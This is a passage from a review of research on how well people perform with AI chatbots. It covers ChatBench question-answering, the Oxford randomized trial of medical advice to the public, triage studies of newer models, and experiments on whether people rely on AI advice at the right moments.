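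The most revealing conversations are those in which a person using the model got a question wrong that the model alone had answered correctly on all 50 attempts. There were over 300 of these with GPT-4o. In 43% of them the model never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Often the person had asked a related but different question or left out something important. In an invented exchange about the rounding problem, someone types "does 547 round to 500?" and leaves out "to the nearest hundred". The model may then round to the nearest ten, get 550 and reply no, so the person wrongly picks 547.

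Chang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to how people phrase their prompts. They point out that in 69% of the GPT-4o failures, the first message was not a near-exact rephrasing of the question. But this was true of up to 66% of all conversations, since 34% mirrored the benchmark and therefore began with a near-exact rephrasing. The failures may be only slightly unusual in this respect. Stronger evidence for their explanation is that the model so often failed to give an answer that it reliably gave when it had the full question. However, better prompts would not have helped in the remaining 36% of the failures, where the correct answer was on the screen and the person chose something else.

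In Northeastern University's account of research by Christoph Riedl, some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" without ever saying what the question was. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation fit for a 12-year-old. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people who solved reasoning problems with the same two models that Chang and colleagues used. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but not when working alone. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training people in this skill would improve their results. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 points and Llama by 23. This gap is also small, but the two studies are too alike for it to be strong independent confirmation.

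In conversation, people also sometimes reached the right answer on questions that a model almost always got wrong alone. The model itself had supplied the answer in nearly half of those cases, apparently helped by a different way of asking. In about 10% of them, it moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one during the chat. People also rejected wrong answers, more often with Llama than with GPT-4o, which helps explain why the gap between the models narrowed.

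Overall, the chatbots helped much more than they hurt. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after chatting and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some might have caught their mistakes on a second look anyway, but in a pilot, 63 of 66 such corrections matched the answer the chatbot had given. At these rates, someone who gets 50 of 100 questions right alone would gain 27 and lose 5. Someone who gets 90 right would gain about 5 and lose 9, and end up worse off. The rates probably differ for people who score higher alone, who may be better at spotting bad advice, but an average gain doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits.

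### How far the result carries

The study's biggest weakness is that the researchers supplied the questions. A person with a question of her own knows why she is asking and can tell when a reply misses the point, but participants had only the text of each question. As in HALIE, they were also paid workers, here answering thirteen questions in a row (the twelve plus an attention check) for a few dollars. In the pilots, offering 10 cents made little difference to accuracy, but that is little evidence of how accurate people would be if they needed the answers.

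The ban on pasting is harder to judge. Students with a worksheet can paste or photograph a question, so the free-text score may be close to what they would get. The ban makes more sense for questions people think of themselves, because they have no text to paste. But they also have no list of four options, which probably raised accuracy in the study. A person who got a vague reply could still rule out some options, and a random guess was right a quarter of the time.

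The models tested in ChatBench are old now, and newer ones may be better at detecting that something is missing. Repeating the study with the same kind of questions would also be less informative. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All seven scored between about 92% and 96% on a selection of MMLU questions. With scores that close, the systems' ranking through the API barely correlated with their ranking on the chat pages (0.11), even with identical prompts and no human users. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the chat pages scored 3.4 points lower than the APIs. If models get nearly every question right alone, a buyer can no longer learn much from MMLU scores about which one will help people more.

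### Do gains on tests reach users?

ChatBench compared only two models, so it can't show how much users gain as models improve. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks and one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time they took by 8%. The gains were larger for analysis than for work in which the model had to use tools. So general improvements in models do help users, at least by saving them time.

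If people do better when they consider what information a chatbot has, chatbots might also do better if they could infer what their users know. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Researchers usually test language models for it with short stories. In a typical story, someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the model has to predict where that character will look for it.

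Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, applied four methods for improving theory of mind to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. Two were instructions, one to anticipate the user's needs and likely follow-up questions and the other to work out what the user already knew. The remaining two trained the model further on stories, either with worked examples or by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning, which the researchers could apply only to Llama). They tested the seven resulting models on stories and then in conversations, including conversations about the ChatBench questions.

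None of the seven modified models did significantly better than the originals on ChatBench, coding or document editing. Llama with reinforcement learning is the clearest case. Its score on one set of stories rose from 61% to 81%, but its score on the ChatBench questions went from 71.4% to 70.8%. The lack of improvement is less surprising for GPT-4o, because the methods had hardly improved its story scores. On one set, they rose from 49% to 52% at best.

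In these conversations, another model played the user. ChatBench gives some reason to doubt Gong and colleagues' argument that such simulations already match real users well enough on tasks with a right answer. With the unmodified GPT-4o, Gong and colleagues' simulated users got 69% of the college maths questions right, while Chang and colleagues' real participants got 52%. Simulated users may explain themselves too well. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), people described a page layout to a model bit by bit, while most models in the same role gave all the details in their first message. When users leave out so little, the conversation is a weaker test of how well a model guesses what is missing.

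Gong and colleagues recruited 100 people to test emotional support. Each participant chose a problem they could relate to, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and had three rounds of conversation about it. In each round they ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its modified versions, then continued from the reply they liked best. Both instructions had significantly raised GPT-4o's overall scores in simulated conversations of this kind, but the human rankings showed no significant preference. For GPT-4o, the original's average rank was 2.53 and the best modified version's was 2.43, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

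The study was large enough to detect a weak shared preference but could have missed a very slight one. Some people liked sympathy before advice, while others found it long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do. One complaint was that the models "just jump into solutions" without asking questions first.

Training on stories may be the wrong preparation for conversation. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small model on conversations instead. It drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond, and revises the draft if it predicts a complaint. It can also ask a question when it lacks information. On maths problems that it solved together with a user, its accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for a model trained without the predictions. Pushing the model to ask more clarifying questions, the obvious remedy for users who leave things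 out, lowered its scores on maths, coding and writing. But the users were again simulated, by the same model in both training and testing. Some of the gain may come from learning that model's habits, and measuring how much would require a trial with people.

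## Medical advice to the public: the Oxford trial of 1,298 people

The stakes are higher in medical advice than in ChatBench, where a wrong answer cost the participant 10 cents. A person who asks a chatbot about a sudden, severe headache may need an ambulance. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomized trial whether chatbots help members of the public work out what might be wrong and where to go for care. The team, led from the University of Oxford, published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They cite surveys in which one in six American adults reported asking chatbots about health at least once a month.

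### Ten invented patients

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each scenario also describes the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including details that don't matter, because real patients also have to work out what is relevant. The doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right level of care. The five options were self-care at home, a routine appointment with a GP (a family doctor), urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department, and an ambulance.

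Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider for each scenario. The researchers merged the four lists, so participants got credit for any condition that at least one of these doctors listed.

Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which mostly meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants did up to two scenarios each, until every group had given 600 responses.

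For each scenario, participants were asked which healthcare service they needed and why. For the second question, they were told to name every medical condition they considered relevant to the decision. The second answer counted as correct if it contained at least one condition from the merged list.

The researchers preregistered the experiment with people but added the tests of models alone afterwards. They also had to depart from their plan and replace 98 participants when some of the chatbots stopped responding. Few people dropped out after starting the scenarios, and the numbers were similar in all four groups.

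### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues gave each model the full text of every scenario and the participants' questions, and collected 60 responses per scenario. They then searched the participants' conversations and final answers for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
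| Participant's final answer contains one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Averaged over the three models, chatbots given the whole scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Participants included one in their final answers at most 34% of the time, a further drop of at least 35 points. The second loss may be larger than this, because some participants probably named a condition they already knew about.

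The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34% of chatbot users named one, their odds were 34 to 66, or about 0.52. The control group's odds were then about 0.91, which means that a little under half of its answers contained a relevant condition. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

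No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in how often people chose the right care. Overall, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the confidence interval for a difference between two groups extends about 6 percentage points either way. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit or harm, but probably not a large one.

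An evaluation based on participants' opinions would have been more favorable to the technology. In a survey after the task, Bean and colleagues found that GPT-4o users were significantly more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been no better at choosing care and had named fewer relevant conditions.

### Facts that never reached the chatbot

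To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, either because the chatbot asked or on their own initiative, but the other nine did not. In a conversation about gallstones, for example, the person never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

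In the most alarming example, two people asked GPT-4o about the same brain bleed. Both described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to wording, since one person wrote "worst headache ever" and the other only "terrible". But the person who got the right advice had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, so GPT-4o had some reason to treat the two messages differently. It wrongly recommended rest to the other person without first asking how the headache had started.

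Some of the errors were the chatbots' alone. Two chatbots focused on a single term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. Another recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Users sometimes narrowed the discussion themselves with questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a yes or no instead of a list of possibilities. Thirty conversations are too few to measure how often these things happen.

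Unlike doctors, most patients haven't learned which facts matter. A small study of legal advice suggests that this is a general problem for people without expert knowledge. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 undergraduates, half of them law majors, to read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then describe each case from memory to a legal assistant and ask whether the plaintiff would win. The law majors included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as key to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, so even a long message may leave out important facts.

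With eight people per group, the size of this gap is very uncertain. The students were also recalling someone else's dispute, and a real plaintiff would know her own case much better. But she still might not realise that the date on a letter, for example, could decide it. When Zhang and colleagues gave three language models consultations with key details missing, the models explicitly told the user that details were missing only 4% to 7% of the time, and went straight to predicting a verdict 34% to 41% of the time.

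### Answers that people did not use

Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

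One of the trial's authors, a GP, offers a simpler explanation in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*: participants did not always notice the diagnosis in the conversation, or remember it when they wrote their answers. Both explanations may be right. A long reply can make the one important condition easy to miss among several harmless ones, and a person with no medical training has little basis for choosing between them. Two participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The next section covers whether people trust a model at the right moments.

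Some people corrected a chatbot's mistakes. In a conversation about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Exam scores as evidence of safety

Developers often cite scores on licensing exams as evidence of their models' medical knowledge. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from such exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and tested the same three models on them.

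The models mostly scored above 60% on the exam, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition, and in 26 it was also higher than the share who chose the right care. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users got the right answer. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and conversations with simulated patients didn't predict those results well either.

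The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there were only ten scenarios and some of the matched exam topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, as few as each subject in HALIE's quiz. The difference in level between exam scores and trial results is harder to dismiss. An exam question presents the relevant facts in medical language and offers a short list of answers. The people in the trial had to choose the facts themselves, put them into words, and decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe. A failing exam score would be a good reason not to release a medical chatbot, but a passing score is almost no evidence that the public can use it safely.

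This view is now fairly common among medical researchers. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write that exam-style benchmarks provide an early signal, but that researchers increasingly consider them insufficient for judging clinical readiness. The usual alternative is "human evaluation", which seldom involves patients. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 healthcare studies that used it. The most common evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty, generally in panels of five or fewer. A doctor's rating of a reply's accuracy and clarity doesn't show whether a worried person would have asked the question that produced it.

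### Invented illnesses, low pay and generous scoring

Bean and colleagues gave healthy participants written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that the participants felt none of the urgency or stress of a real emergency. Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may talk differently to a chatbot about their own health. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. A sick person can answer questions that the script doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on the spot. But sick people also have to put their symptoms into words themselves, while the scenarios described them in plain language, and many participants still left some out.

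Participants earned only £2.25 each, which probably encouraged some of them to rush. Rushing could explain part of the gap between how well people did with the models and how well the models did alone. But the control group earned the same and named relevant conditions more often than people using the models. Low pay could explain that difference only if rushing did more harm in a chat than in a web search. This is possible, since someone in a hurry could send one vague message and accept the first reply.

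The scoring of conditions is a more serious problem. A patient doesn't need to know the name of her illness to get to hospital. The method also favors long lists, because one match is enough and wrong names don't lower the score. When tested alone, the models could list any number of conditions, while participants named 1.33 on average, so some of the fall from 95% to 34% may just reflect shorter lists.

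The question about care avoids this problem, since everyone chose from the same five options. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on it, about 12 points above the best group of chatbot users, and for Llama 3 the gap between model and users was not statistically significant. The control group named more conditions than the chatbot users but chose care no better. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. For the choice of care, which matters most to a patient's safety, the trial supports only the weaker claim that chatbots made no detectable difference.

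### Newer models, tested alone

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, told CNA that the company had retired the model used in the study and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. The GP writing in Business Standard replied that studies of triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) with newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

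The best-known of these studies tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) collected 960 responses to 60 scenarios written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

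Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the test itself caused much of this failure. Its prompts told the model to choose A, B, C or D even if it would normally ask a clarifying question. The researchers compared this format with free-form answers on an asthma emergency, with 25 attempts in each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

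This is good evidence against treating 52% as the product's failure rate in real use, but it does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models through APIs. Across all 17 of their scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time in response to messages written to sound like a patient's. Language models wrote those messages, and each conversation had only one message and one reply.

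A later comparison of chatbots on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These differences matter to anyone choosing a chatbot, but neither this comparison nor the two studies of triage format had laypeople talk to the models. In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so a better model could hardly improve on that score. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred when people used the models, and only a trial with people can show whether that has changed.

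### Trials with real patients

The largest study of people with symptoms of their own comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four deliberately sought more information, using a fixed list of questions, a flexible list, or questions the chatbot came up with itself.

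Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and clinicians checked 517 of these cases. A chatbot's answer counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis. The versions that followed a list of standard medical questions were accurate 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were accurate 72.1% of the time, which was not a significant difference. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. This suggests that people in the Oxford trial could have supplied many of the missing facts if a chatbot had asked.

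SymptomAI's suggestions were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask questions. However, Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's list, not what the user understood or did, so their results leave out the step where participants in Oxford lost at least half of the correct suggestions. The study also had no group that used a search engine, so it can't show whether people were better off with the chatbot.

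Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a system in conditions closer to ordinary medicine. They had 100 patients of a Boston clinic chat with AMIE, a medical system from Google, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat over a video link, ready to interrupt, but never had to. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the patients' final diagnoses and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the right one in 90% of cases.

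This figure is close to what the models scored on their own in the Oxford trial, but the conditions were much more favourable. AMIE led the interview, and clinic staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care. The study also excluded mental health complaints and patients without a computer. The patients' doctors saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have nudged some diagnoses towards it. The patients already had an appointment, so they didn't have to decide whether to stay home or call an ambulance. The study had no comparison group.

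In October 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* reported on a trial offered to 5,960 adults through the Google Health app. The trial compared two versions of an assistant that guides people through preparing for a doctor's visit to a chatbot with minimal instructions. Assistant users were more likely to report feeling prepared and confident about what to ask. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial were also keen to recommend the tool, even though it hadn't improved their decisions.

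None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison by having people with a current chatbot and people without one decide where to go for care. There is good evidence that a chatbot can get more of the facts by asking for them, but it is unknown whether people now make better decisions as a result. According to Newsmax, the Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time. Choosing a control group will be harder now because many people who only search the web will still read an AI's answer, whereas AI summaries were uncommon in search results in 2024.

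### Whether chatbots ask before they advise

People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before it answers theirs. In interviews and tests, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople valued a chatbot that asked for context, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. Consumer chatbots may not ask for context by default.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). They wrote four cases that begin with a short, vague message and become more worrying as the patient reveals more. One starts with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Later the patient mentions thirst, diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together suggest ketoacidosis.

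In 9 of the 12 combinations of four cases and three models, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also contained questions, but a patient who feels awful might stop reading at the advice on what to eat. The other 3 combinations all came from the case that opened with "chest hurt", where every model began with emergency warning signs and questions. The models were most likely to give self-care advice too early when the opening message sounded harmless, which is when a hidden danger is easiest to miss.

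Giving advice before asking questions isn't always unsafe. Telling someone who is vomiting to sip water, for example, does little harm. When a patient stated a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. Hua and colleagues ran each combination only once, with scripted patients, so their counts show that it is easy to find models advising before they ask, but not how common this is.

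Newer models may know more without asking better questions. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test based on electronic health records, GPT-4o failed to ask about past medical history 66% of the time, and the much newer GPT-5.5 failed 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 did repeat its own questions far less often. Missing questions were not the only failure in *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which examined 943 failed consultations with three older models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, but in 40% it had enough information and still didn't commit to a diagnosis.

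Hua and colleagues repeated their test after telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to affect urgency before giving any advice. Self-care advice in the first reply fell from 9 of 12 combinations to none. But in the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked in its first reply about long-term illness or medication, the question that would have uncovered the diabetes.

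## Measuring whether people trust a model at the right moments

Participants in the Oxford trial were hardly better than chance at picking the right conditions from a chatbot's suggestions. HCI researchers study this problem as one of reliance, which means acting on a system's advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and it can change without reliance changing. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a tool that answers questions about academic papers and links each claim to its evidence. They reported trusting the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. A sample this small could have missed a modest change.

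### Reliance as a set of rates

The usual set-up comes from older research on advice-taking. A participant answers a question, sees the model's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer, as in ChatBench's answer-first condition. If the first answer already matches the advice, the researcher can't tell whether the person relied on it, so analyses often drop those cases. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

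weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

This measures how much people changed their answers, but not whether they should have. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure both, and defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

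Suppose a chatbot disagrees with a woman's first answer on 100 yes/no questions and is right on 70 of them, so her first answers were right on the other 30. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Chatbot's advice | She accepts it | She rejects it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (70 questions) | 56 | 14 | Underreliance: 14/70 = 20% |
| Wrong (30 questions) | 21 | 9 | Overreliance: 21/30 = 70% |

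She ends up with 56 + 9 = 65 correct answers, up from 30, yet she accepts 70% of the wrong advice. If a newer chatbot were right on 90 of the 100 and she accepted advice at the same two rates, she would get 75 right, ten more than before, without being any better at spotting errors. To measure how well she spots them, researchers can divide the share of right advice she accepts by the share of wrong advice she accepts. Her ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, and a ratio of 1 would mean that she couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

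*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance more broadly, to include relying on an AI without adequate checking. That could include someone who accepts a correct answer without reading it, which the table would count as a success.

### An experiment on hedged answers

A model might reduce overreliance by expressing doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people and eight difficult yes/no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search engine with a language model, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants saw the answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A".

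One group saw the answers without hedging. Two groups saw a hedge on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

The questions were too hard for most people to give a meaningful first answer, so Kim and colleagues compared how often each group agreed with the system. The group without AI shows how often people would have agreed with it anyway.

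| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the system | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct answer | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not significant. The group without AI was the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the system was wrong half the time. On questions the system got wrong, people who saw unhedged answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

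An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within the same group. When the system was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52%, and an impersonal one raised it from 33% to 48%. When the system was right, the first-person hedge lowered accuracy from 92% to 89%, and the impersonal one lowered it from 95% to 83%. So hedging reduced overreliance but led to some underreliance.

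Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. The hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so they didn't help people tell which were which. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, a first-person hedge would have lowered people's accuracy by about 2 percentage points and an impersonal one by about 9. Hedges can help with a system this accurate only if they appear mostly on its wrong answers.

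Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that worked best.

Small changes in how a model expresses confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". They relied less on "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) than on the plainer "I would answer it's" (68%). These effects are far larger than those in the medical experiment, probably because Copilot's answers also came with an explanation and links.

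### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented model that was again right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's results, on the assumption that a more accurate model would not change how often people accept right answers or how often they accept wrong ones.

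| Answer came with | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy, model right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 22% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 27% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 20% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. With the unreliable model, people were most accurate when given sources alone, but with a model that is right 90% of the time, they would do better with both sources and explanations.

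Overreliance was high partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible from the start. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's links.

Even so, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In an earlier think-aloud study by the same team, people clicked on sources more often (64% against 26%), perhaps because a researcher was watching.

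Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People still accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't.

More recent work suggests that explanations do less damage when people can easily check them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave people a claim to fact-check, a model's verdict and two passages of evidence that they could open with a click. Some also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted text, a short justification or the model's step-by-step reasoning. The explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants often used the evidence to identify misleading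 explanations.

### Warnings

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Other versions highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or gave the reasoning without the final answer.

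On the reasoning questions, only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The other two versions helped people resist bad advice but also seemed to make them less likely to follow good advice. None of the three improved appropriate reliance on the bean task. Across all versions, people answered 36% of the reasoning questions correctly on their own and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

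In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then received advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that contradicted their diagnosis. Students changed about 15% of their answers without a warning and 16% with one. The title overstates this result. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Because the cases fitted both diagnoses, the trial measured how much students relied on the advice but not whether they were right to rely on it.

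*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer, or take it as a sign of honesty. Ten-minute experiments can't test whether people learn to ignore a disclaimer.

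### Are people and AI better together?

The woman in the invented example got 65 answers right, but she would have got 70 by accepting everything. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

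On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison varied a lot with the task and with whether people or AI did better alone.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
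| Decision tasks (choosing among options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance. The effect of relative ability is clearer. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and together they reached 69%, below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

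Most of those experiments used older, specialised AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* restricted to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. It found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a test of the AI alone. Without that test, a study can show that AI helped people, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI would have alone.

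### Sandwiching: questioning an unreliable assistant

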